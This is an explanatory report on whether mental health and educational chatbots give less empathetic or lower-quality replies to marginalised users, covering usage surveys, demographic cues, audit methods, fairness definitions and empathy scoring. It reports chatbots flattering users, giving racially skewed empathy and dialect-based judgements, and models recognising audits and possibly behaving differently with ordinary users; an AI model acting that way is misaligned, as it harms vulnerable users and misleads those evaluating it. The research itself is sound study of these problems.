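# Bias in the emotional responses of mental health and educational chatbots

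## What these chatbots do and what could go wrong

A chatbot's emotional responses are biased when the warmth, concern, praise or criticism in its replies changes with the user's race, gender, sexuality, class, disability or language background, and nothing in the user's request explains the change. Researchers look for this bias mainly in mental health support, where people write to chatbots about loneliness, panic and suicidal thoughts, and in education, where students and teachers use them to explain lessons and comment on essays. In both settings, the tone of a reply is part of the help, because a frightened person needs to feel understood and a student needs to learn which paragraph fails without giving up on the essay. People who already face discrimination may get replies that are polite and fluent but less useful than those other people get.

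### How a chatbot produces a reply

Each of these products uses a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece better, and then trains it further to give the kinds of reply that human raters, or other models standing in for them, score highly. Those numbers are normally fixed by the time anyone opens the app, but the text the model receives differs from user to user. That text includes a system prompt (instructions from the company that runs the product, which users normally don't see), perhaps some stored notes about the user, and the conversation so far. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The software usually picks with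 some randomness, so the same message can get two different replies.

The model therefore processes a fact about the user in the same way as the user's question. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of automated comments on school essays, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) told models to act as a middle school English teacher and write the comments that would best address the student's needs. In some runs they added one sentence, for instance that the student had a learning disability designation, but did not tell the models what to do with it. If the comments change, the change comes from associations that the models acquired in training.

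Training also makes chatbots generally inclined to agree with users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public questions for Congress, describes them as flattering and likely to reinforce a user's perspective rather than challenge it. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026, no single fix stops this. Users have to change their settings or prompts, and companies have to adjust system prompts, the reward signals used in training and much else.

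### Kinds of chatbot

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on almost anything. Their makers did not design them primarily for emotional support, as Wei (2025) told a US House committee, but many people use them for personal advice, therapy and companionship. Wei's testimony also lists possible benefits for these users, including cheap and immediate information, a nonjudgmental place to reflect, and referrals to care. People often use the same assistant for both schoolwork and emotional support. A 15-year-old in Texas quoted in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) uses a chatbot to set himself practice questions. Before a chemistry test he also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?", which is hard to classify as either schoolwork or distress.

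OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The product has a Study mode, and the company promises that it will behave less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates technology for children, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. This rating concerns the safety of young people in general, not differences between groups of them.

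Dedicated mental health apps have a narrower purpose: they teach users about mental health, guide them through breathing or therapeutic exercises, or provide companionship between appointments with a counsellor. Developers report training these apps on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. Some companies also report randomised trials, but the experts GAO consulted want more and better ones. By November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

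Companion apps such as Character.AI offer a character to talk to as a friend, a partner or a figure in a story. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Robb reported that 72% of them had used an AI companion and that 33% used one for social interaction and relationships, a category that included emotional support, role-play and romance.

In education, some chatbots tutor students directly. The better ones lead students towards the answer instead of giving it to them. In *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most*, Schwartz (2026) sees some promise in these tutors, but argues that general-purpose chatbots are now hurting learning because students mostly use them to offload thinking.

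Teachers also have tools that draft comments on student writing. Tan and colleagues name Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo as systems that US school districts are piloting. The student may never use the model directly, because the teacher or the school's software supplies the essay and any other information. Students may therefore have no say over what is disclosed about them, while people who write to a support chatbot have at least some. Tan and colleagues point out that companies now have databases linking test scores, attendance and disciplinary records with race, gender and socioeconomic status.

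### How many people use them

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Spotlight*. The figure matches a survey by the research organisation RAND. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people in that age range in November 2025. They found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million young people nationwide, had used a chatbot this way, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share who had received counselling from a mental health professional at a similar 19.8%.

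The figure counts anyone who had ever used a chatbot for advice, even once, by the time they answered in 2025. Among those users, 42.8% did so at least monthly, or roughly 8% of the whole age group. RAND's researchers asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which is a much lower threshold than illness. They also did not separate therapy chatbots from general ones, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out. With about a thousand respondents, sampling error alone is at least two percentage points either way. Those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot (an adjusted odds ratio of 1.89), so the users are not simply people with nowhere else to go.

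Other surveys have very different results because their questions differ. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots and that 12% have used them for emotional support or advice. Age probably explains part of the gap with RAND, whose sample runs up to 21. In McBain and colleagues' data, the odds of use at ages 18 to 21 were 3.65 times those at 12 to 14. A much higher figure comes from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group. According to NPR, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A higher figure is to be expected because that wording covers companionship as well as coping.

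The closest 2026 figure for schools comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), in which 70% of US teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May (Education Week, 2026). Among the teenagers who use AI, 63% get an answer to their schoolwork from it in some form, and 66% say it helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster, which gives this second group more to lose from a poor explanation.

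RAND's American Youth Panel, which supplied the mental health figure, also covers homework, so it allows a closer comparison. The share of middle school, high school and college students on the panel who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025 (eSchool News, 2026). By the end of 2025, using AI for homework was about three times as common as ever having used it for mental health advice.

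Many users are younger than the minimum age that popular chatbots set, which is generally 13. Nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Use and trust also vary between groups. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to do the same, and *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that opinions on whether chatbots help lonely or depressed people differ by age and race. All of these figures are American, and they describe people's own use of chatbots, so they exclude students whose teachers paste their essays into a feedback tool.

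### What a worse reply looks like

An *emotional response* is the feeling and stance a reply conveys, including its warmth, concern, praise, reproach and encouragement, and its account of what the user feels and why. The term describes the text, not whether the chatbot has feelings. *Service quality* is how well a reply, or a series of replies, meets the user's need for sound support, correct handling of risk or useful teaching. A warm reply can still overlook a suicide risk, and useful feedback on an essay can be dry.

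A *marginalised user* is someone from a group that faces discrimination or disadvantage in their society. Studies define these groups differently. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on replies to people in distress, counts gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled and immigrant users as marginalised, and straight, cisgender, White and Christian users as the majority. In Indonesia, where most people are Muslim, the religious categories would presumably be reversed. Tan and colleagues use a broader definition, attributes that depart from what a school treats as normal, which includes low achievement and poor motivation. Those attributes can attract prejudice, but they are not groups in the sense meant here.

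Suppose two nurses send a general assistant the same message, saying they have slept badly since the hospital moved them to rotating shifts and are dreading Monday. One adds that she is Muslim and would like a routine that leaves room for her prayers. The assistant asks the other nurse how her shifts rotate, suggests a way to adjust her sleep before the change, and helps her draft a note to the ward manager. It gives the Muslim nurse a routine that includes her prayers but hardly mentions her shifts. Although she never mentioned prejudice, it also writes a kind paragraph about how hard prejudice at work is and how strong she must be to bear it, then suggests that she find a community support group.

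Or suppose two 13-year-olds hand in identical essays arguing for a longer lunch break. The third paragraph makes a bold claim without evidence. Their teacher runs both essays through a feedback tool. One student gets a comment on that paragraph, with a question about what facts would persuade a principal. The other student, whose profile lists him as Hispanic, gets praise for his passion and powerful voice, and a corrected comma. He is pleased, but his next essay also makes a claim without evidence.

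Both cases are invented. Such cases are hard to catch in practice because each person sees only one reply, and it contains nothing rude to complain about. User ratings might not expose the problem either. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of those who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers caution that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the guidance. Since 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this, often no parent, friend or clinician was in a position to notice a poor answer.

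### The argument in five premises

The claim that these chatbots give marginalised users a worse service rests on five premises:

1. The model picks up the user's background, because someone states it or because other details suggest it.
2. Its emotional response then changes.
3. The change is not justified tailoring, meaning an adjustment that suits the user's own stated circumstances or needs.
4. The change lowers service quality.
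5. The loss falls mainly on marginalised users.

Each premise can fail separately. A tutor that receives only an algebra problem has very little information about the student, so the first premise may not hold. A model may also be told someone's identity outright and answer as it would anyone else. The second premise would then fail, but the answer might still be poor, since the person may have had a reason for mentioning their identity.

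The third premise seems the hardest to settle, because good support and good teaching both involve adapting to the person. Discrimination has documented effects on mental health, and Goel and colleagues accept that attending to it, when relevant, can be part of appropriate support. They object to inferring why a particular person is unhappy from the fact that their group suffers more on average. In teaching, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that effective feedback takes account of individual needs. A student who is still learning English may well want plainer vocabulary, but is less likely to want a lower standard of argument. When an experiment finds that a chatbot's replies differ, someone still has to judge whether the difference suited the person who received the reply.

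An unwarranted change is not always harmful, because a reply can lose some warmth and still give all the same advice. If flattery is a fault in these systems, the change could even help the group that gets less of it, whatever the reason for the difference.

The last premise distinguishes bias from generally poor service. Schwartz's complaint about general-purpose chatbots concerns students as a whole, and GAO's remarks on flattery apply to every user. These faults are serious, but they don't support the argument here if they affect everyone equally. Majority users could also be worse served, for example if a model asked careful questions of people who mentioned a minority identity and gave everyone else a stock answer. The comparison is always between users, so even if Wei's list of benefits is entirely correct and a marginalised user is better off with a chatbot than with no help, that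 user could still get less from it than other people do.

The premises must also all be true of the same product, the same group and the same kind of message. Proof that an essay tool is lenient with Black students would not show that a support chatbot misjudges a Black user's distress, or that it treats a disabled user the same way.

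## How a user's background reaches the chatbot and how bias is tested

A chatbot can treat people differently because of their background only if the text it processes contains some sign of that background. Researchers call such a sign a *demographic cue*. It can be an explicit statement, such as "I'm a Black woman", or just a turn of phrase. Whether a chatbot looks biased can depend on which cue the researchers chose and what they compared.

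### Six ways in

The simplest way for users to reveal their background is to state it, as people asking for support often do. Sometimes they have to, since a trans teenager can hardly ask for advice about coming out without saying they are trans. Names can also suggest a user's background, and a user may sign a message, paste in an email or give a first name when opening an account. Users may also reveal their background without meaning to, through dialect or topic, for example by writing in African American English or asking how to revise while fasting for Ramadan.

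The last two cues come from outside the current conversation. Some assistants store notes on what a user has told them and add them to later prompts, so a remark about a disability in March could still affect a reply about exam nerves in June. In schools, student records can supply similar information, such as the learning disability designation that Tan and colleagues added to some of their prompts.

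These routes differ greatly in strength. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took questions about symptoms, salaries and legal rights and added a cue to each: a first name, an explicit statement of race, or an earlier conversation with a real user. For the dialect cue, they had a model rewrite the question in African American English and a native speaker review the results. They then asked three models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black". The ranges for names come from three name lists.

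| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A model seems likely to pick up a user's background when the user states it, but it is doubtful that a single indirect cue is enough. However, a model may not need to identify the user's group for its answers to change. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models, so the wording itself was enough to affect them. When models did guess, the guess usually affected their answers more than the cue did. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White.

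Stored memory has been studied less. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon, gave 15 models a standard multiple-choice test of emotional understanding. A typical question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The researchers put a profile of an invented user in the system prompt. This user was either privileged or disadvantaged and had no connection to Kevin. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the right answer might reasonably vary with background.

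Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right with no profile, 80.1% with a privileged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Most of the drop came from having any profile in the prompt, and the difference between the two profiles was less than one question in 33. Several other strong models also did slightly better with privileged profiles, while Qwen2.5 7B did clearly better with disadvantaged ones (65.6% against 58.7%). This is decent evidence that irrelevant notes about a user can interfere with how a model reads emotion, but weaker evidence that the effect is consistently worse for disadvantaged users.

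### Guessing who wrote a post

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) ran an early check of what a model could guess about a writer. They collected 12,513 posts from mental health forums on Reddit and asked GPT-4 to predict each writer's ethnicity, age and gender, with the option of making no prediction. The prompt included two worked examples. In one, the writer called herself an Asian teenager. In the other, GPT-4 had concluded that a writer was Black partly because she mentioned knotless braids.

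One of the researchers then labelled 100 random posts by hand, marking an attribute as unknown whenever the text left any doubt. GPT-4's labels matched these for race in 94% of posts, for age in 84% and for gender in 81%. In most of the mismatches, the researcher had marked the attribute as unknown and GPT-4 had given a specific label.

Those percentages measure agreement with one careful reader rather than accuracy, because nobody asked the posters who they were. A post with no clue to race presumably counted as agreement if both the reader and GPT-4 declined to guess. If so, the 94% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 could identify a writer's race. The model was also a June 2023 version, so the result is mostly of historical interest. The more worrying finding is that GPT-4 tended to guess when a person would decline to.

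*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) had Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese reasoning model, guess seven attributes of the users in 7,481 real conversations, then checked the guesses against the users' self-reported backgrounds. The model did better than always guessing the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity it scored 68.4, while always guessing the most common group would have scored 73.2. Most of the conversations were about opinions, values and everyday requests, and someone who describes their family and their worst week at length probably reveals more. The English proficiency result matters for schools. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work on student essays in which models also predicted English proficiency better than gender, so a student who is still learning English may be the easiest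 to identify from writing alone.

### Dialect

The best-known dialect experiment adapts a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, did the same with text. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each text *t* in a template *v*, such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and computed

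P(x | v(t); θ),

the probability that the model θ continues with the word *x*, for instance "intelligent" or "lazy". Comparing this probability across 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English shows which words a model associates with the dialect. The researchers also used tweets that did not match in meaning, since people who write differently tend to write about different things, and got broadly the same results.

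Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives among their strongest associations. When African American English was the only cue, the strongest associations were all negative. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, models convicted writers of African American English 68.7% of the time and writers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for writers of African American English and 22.8% for writers of standard English. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about African Americans when the group was named, but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. The researchers also tested Appalachian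 English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

This seems to me strong evidence of prejudice in those models, but nobody in the experiment was asking for help.

 

The models judged a stranger from a tweet, which is quite different from answering a person in distress. Word In Black's *Is AI Failing Black Americans in Healthcare?* warns that dialect prejudice could also worsen the advice Black teenagers get about depression or anxiety. The article reports that Black youth in RAND's survey were more than five times as likely as White youth to seek such advice from a chatbot at least monthly, though the sample had only 95 Black respondents. The concern is reasonable, but researchers would need to test chatbots' replies to confirm it.

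### Real conversations and their topics

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a user's background changes the advice a model gives. They used 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,396 people who had reported their own gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. They placed each conversation before the same set of questions, so that the model would treat each question as that person's next message. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

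For each question, the researchers checked whether Llama 3's or Qwen3's answers differed significantly between groups. In some subject areas, answers to more than half the questions differed between Black and White users, or between women and men. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, by just over $400 at most, but were generally more likely to tell them to seek medical attention. Qwen3 gave this advice less often to non-binary users than to men.

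The figure of "more than half the questions" counts all detectable differences, whatever their size. With thousands of conversations behind every question, even a tiny change in the probability of "Yes" can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also chose those on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. The conversations differed in much more than style. Some people had stated their identity, and the researchers did not separate those cases from the rest.

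Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this experiment with three other models and a second set of conversations, and recorded the models' actual answers. At most about 2.5 answers in 50 differed between any two groups, and the largest gap in recommended salary was $571. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000, and the topic of the conversation best predicted the change. Chats about luxury travel raised the recommendation, while chats about job hunting or a tight budget lowered it.

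Younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary advice. Adding topic to the statistical analysis reduced the influence of the demographic variables by about 14%. Topic therefore explains part of the group differences but leaves much unexplained, so bias in the models cannot be ruled out. Even a model with no information about a user's group can give that group different advice on average, because it responds to topics that some groups raise more often.

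### Two definitions of fair treatment

Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition of fairness. Let *Y* be a score for the reply, such as its warmth, and let *A* be the user's group, which can be *a* or *b*. *Demographic parity* requires that

P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | A = b)

for every possible score *y*. In words, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Researchers often check only whether the averages match, as Gabriel and colleagues did.

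Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that concerns individuals. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write *Y(a)* for the score the person's reply gets as a member of group *a*, *Y(b)* for the score it would have got in group *b*, and *X* for everything else observed about the person, including the message. *Counterfactual fairness* then requires

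P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(b) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, who really belongs to group *a*. Demographic parity compares different people.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), one of the original proposers of counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that parity is a purely statistical property of groups, and that a system can satisfy it while treating individuals differently because of their group.

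The phrase "had that person belonged to a different group" is part of the difficulty because someone has to choose which imaginary world to consider, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The overall gap counts as bias if an imagined change of sex also changes which department a person applies to, but most of the gap disappears if the department stays fixed. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it implies demographic parity in this example, even though the choice of department distorts that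 measure.

Chatbot researchers usually check for bias with a *paired test*, in which they send a model two messages that have the same topic and wording except for a demographic cue.

### How one bot can pass and fail

Consider an invented support bot. Its replies score 1.5 for warmth on posts about bereavement and 1.0 on posts about exams, whoever writes them. Bereavement makes up 80% of group A's posts and 40% of group B's. The averages are therefore

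- group A: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.4
- group B: 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2

In an *observational comparison*, which uses messages that different people wrote, replies to group B are 14% less warm, but a paired test on the same bot shows no difference.

An observational comparison can also miss real bias. Suppose the bot becomes colder to group A by 0.2 on every post, scoring 1.3 on bereavement and 0.8 on exams. Group A's average falls to 1.2, the same as group B's. The observational comparison now shows no difference, although a paired test would show that every member of group A gets a colder reply.

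Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing posts on the same topic, but they can only adjust for differences they have recorded. They also need to know who wrote each post. Gabriel and colleagues sorted real Reddit posts by the identity GPT-4 inferred for each writer, so their "Black posters" are people GPT-4 classified as Black. Posts that reveal the writer's race may also be unusual in other ways. In a small paired test on 11 posts with no detectable identity, they found only slight variation in the empathy of GPT-4's responses, despite significant gaps in its responses to the real posts.

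Paired tests can miss unequal service. If students panicking about exams need as much warmth as the bereaved, the invented bot serves group B worse on average, and fixing its exam replies would help group B most. No paired test would reveal this, because the bot's replies don't depend on the writer's group. Inserting a cue can also produce a message nobody would write. When the cue is a disclosure, it may change what the person is asking for, so a different reply could be justified tailoring.

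Even a well-run paired test can give different results depending on the cue it uses. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least one pair of cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. A single cue would have shown bias in a different direction from the majority of cues in about a third of cases for race and just under a quarter for gender. The models answered with one word or one number, so the results do not directly concern tone, but there is no obvious reason to expect tone to be more stable.

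The format of the question can matter as much as the person's demographics. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after statistical correction. Their method did detect artificial disparities of known size that they had planted to test it. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also recognised obvious audits nearly every time, so they may behave differently with ordinary users.

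### Telling bias from chance

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so a careful test has to check whether changing the user's identity affects the answer more than repeating the message does. The audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is a good example of how to do this and how to report finding no difference.

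Human clinicians in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, and the audit tested whether language models do the same. Its main part used 50 cases written by a clinician. In each case, the researchers varied the patient's gender (man or woman) and race (four options). One condition stated the patient's identity, and the other implied race only through a first name. The researchers ran these cases through 17 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and ran six shorter cases of their own through all 24 configurations in the study. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment.

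In a pilot, the models mostly copied the patient's own pain rating when a case included one. This left no judgement in which bias could appear, so the researchers removed the rating.

The researchers measured chance variation by sending identical prompts with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. The share of answers that changed is the *noise floor*. For one small model, ministral-3, the pain rating changed in about 35% of these repeated prompts in the first part of the study. An auditor who swapped "White" for "Black" and saw a third of the ratings change might have mistaken this chance variation for racial bias. Across the larger study, changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did.

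The number of comparisons is also a problem. A result conventionally counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Across this study's 1,386 comparisons, chance could produce up to 69 significant results on average even if identity never mattered. Young and Matthews found 25, and none remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms across the whole study.

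They also used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons within each configuration, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. For example, one model in the first part of the study rated Hispanic women's pain slightly higher than White men's, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the seven comparisons in that configuration raised the p-value to 0.103, which is not significant. Six differences in the main study remained significant after this correction. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and in each, the model either rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often.

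Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the difference is small, since a tiny study can miss even a large one. In an *equivalence test*, the researcher sets the largest acceptable difference and checks whether the plausible range of the true difference lies entirely within that limit. Young and Matthews set the limit at one point on the 10-point pain scale, half the change that earlier research treats as clinically important, and every difference in pain rating passed. That limit is generous, but on the 50 clinician-written cases, all but one of 238 differences also passed at a quarter of a point.

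The researchers acknowledge that the opioid results are weaker. On their six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 cases, most differences in offering an opioid were within 10 points, but many configurations offered one to nearly every White man, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often. One small model gave each case the same pain rating regardless of identity or seed, so its equal ratings across groups are uninformative. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, and they call the analysis exploratory.

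The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The audit is good evidence against a large racial gap in these pain ratings. Its main limitation for emotional support is that the models played a physician filling in a form, so it does not measure warmth or what a chatbot would say to the patient.

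### Why one name is not enough

A name suggests age, class and region as well as race, and a model may respond differently to a particular name for no identifiable reason. In the first part of the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of the White men, who were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model takes White men's pain less seriously. The gap probably reflects a response to the name Greg Baker, but the researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names.

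Using many names largely solves the problem. Tonneau and colleagues drew 200 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender, from each of three lists that barely overlapped. The names' effects on the models' answers were almost identical from list to list, with a correlation of about 0.99. This makes the result reliable for names, but it provides little evidence about dialect or disclosure.

### Who scores the replies

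A pain rating is already a number, but someone has to judge how warm a paragraph is. Human raters are slow and don't always agree. Two clinical psychologists who rated the empathy of replies for Gabriel and colleagues reached only fair to moderate agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). For their larger comparisons, the researchers trained small classifiers to detect three kinds of empathy.

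Many newer studies use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the replies of other models. It can score thousands of replies at low cost, but it can also introduce the bias being studied. If a reply mentions that the user is Muslim, the judge may score it differently from an otherwise identical reply. It may also give higher scores to long replies or to stock phrases of sympathy that a distressed person would find hollow. Researchers can hide the user's identity from the judge, as Gabriel and colleagues did for their clinicians. They can also give the judge replies that differ only in the user's identity to see whether its scores change, and compare a sample of its scores with those of people from the groups concerned.

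Young and Matthews avoided the problem by making the models answer in fixed fields, but acknowledge that this may have suppressed a bias that free text would reveal. Researchers who study emotional support or essay feedback can't do the same, because users read the free text itself.

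## Whether chatbots show less empathy to some groups

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can be less empathetic to some users than to others comes from a 2024 study by Gabriel and colleagues, who had GPT-4 guess the race of people who posted on mental health forums. In the most quoted result, GPT-4's replies to Black posters were 2 to 15% less empathetic than its replies to White posters or those of unknown race. If the difference is real and race explains it, it supports the second premise, that a chatbot's emotional response changes with the user's background. But the figure depends heavily on how the researchers scored empathy and which posts they compared.

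### How researchers score empathy

An *empathy score* rates the text of a reply for warmth, understanding and interest in the user's experience, not how the user felt on reading it. Several of the studies below use EPITOME, a scale that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) developed with clinical psychologists to study volunteers' replies on support forums (*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*). The scale has three parts, each scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples in the table are possible replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

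| Part | What it covers | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Understanding of what the person feels or is going through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Interest in feelings or experiences the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

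A reply that combined "I feel really sad for you", "This must be terrifying" and "What happened?" would score 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three parts, however good the advice is.

To automate the scoring, Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers to label 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, then used the labels to train a separate classifier for each part of the scale. Each classifier encodes the post and the reply with separate networks, combines the two encodings and chooses a level from 0 to 2. On Reddit replies, the classifiers agreed with the human labels 79% of the time for emotional reaction, 84% for interpretation and 93% for exploration. The 93% is less impressive than it looks because 84% of the Reddit replies contained no exploration. The classifiers sometimes missed a short "Sorry to hear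 that!" in a reply full of instructions, or mistook an offer to talk for a question about the person's feelings.

A more serious weakness is that the classifiers make little use of the original post. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post, accuracy on Reddit fell by less than one percentage point for each part. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) also cites an earlier finding that models tend to ignore the support seeker's words in this task. The score therefore mostly reflects whether a reply contains sympathetic phrases. It is a poor guide to whether those phrases suit the person who wrote the post.

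Empathy scores also depend heavily on the scorer. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, scored the same replies from three small models with the EPITOME classifiers and with GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge, using the same definitions. The classifiers' average interpretation scores for the three models ranged from 0.16 to 0.46, while the judge's ranged from 1.75 to 1.88, close to the maximum. Without human ratings of those replies, it isn't clear which scorer is more accurate. A scorer that is too harsh could still detect a gap between groups, but only if its errors are similar for each group.

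### GPT-4's replies to real posts

Gabriel and colleagues first compared GPT-4 with ordinary Reddit users. Two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written each one. Both rated GPT-4 much higher on emotional reaction (0.86 and 1.11, against 0.23 and 0.50 for people), somewhat higher on exploration, and about the same on interpretation. They also used a five-point scale to rate how well each reply encouraged the poster to make a positive change. The paper reports that GPT-4 was 48% better at this, which matches the first psychologist's average ratings of 3.08 for GPT-4 and 2.08 for people. The second psychologist's ratings imply an advantage of about 35%. One of the two also found GPT-4's replies too direct.

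For the comparison between groups, the researchers used classifiers trained on EPITOME's public data and selected 878 posts according to the race GPT-4 had inferred for the writer: 253 Black, 58 Asian, 47 White and 520 unknown. GPT-4 answered in five styles:

- as a social media post
- as a reply on a mental health forum
- as a clinician
- as a forum reply, with an instruction not to use the writer's race, gender or age
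- as a forum reply, with an instruction to use them

The paper reports that GPT-4's empathy was 2 to 15% lower for Black posters and 5 to 17% lower for Asian posters than for White posters or those of unknown race. Its abstract puts the gap for Black posters at 2 to 13% compared only with posters of unknown race. In three of the five styles, GPT-4 scored significantly lower on emotional reaction for Black posters than for White ones. Overall empathy was also significantly lower for Black posters than for those of unknown race in three styles. Interpretation did not vary significantly by race, and the researchers found no significant differences by gender or age. Only the style that instructed GPT-4 to use demographic information showed no significant racial gap, which makes it a possible remedy.

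People on Reddit showed a similar gap. Their replies scored an average of 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White posters, which is

(0.503 − 0.447) / 0.503 ≈ 11%.

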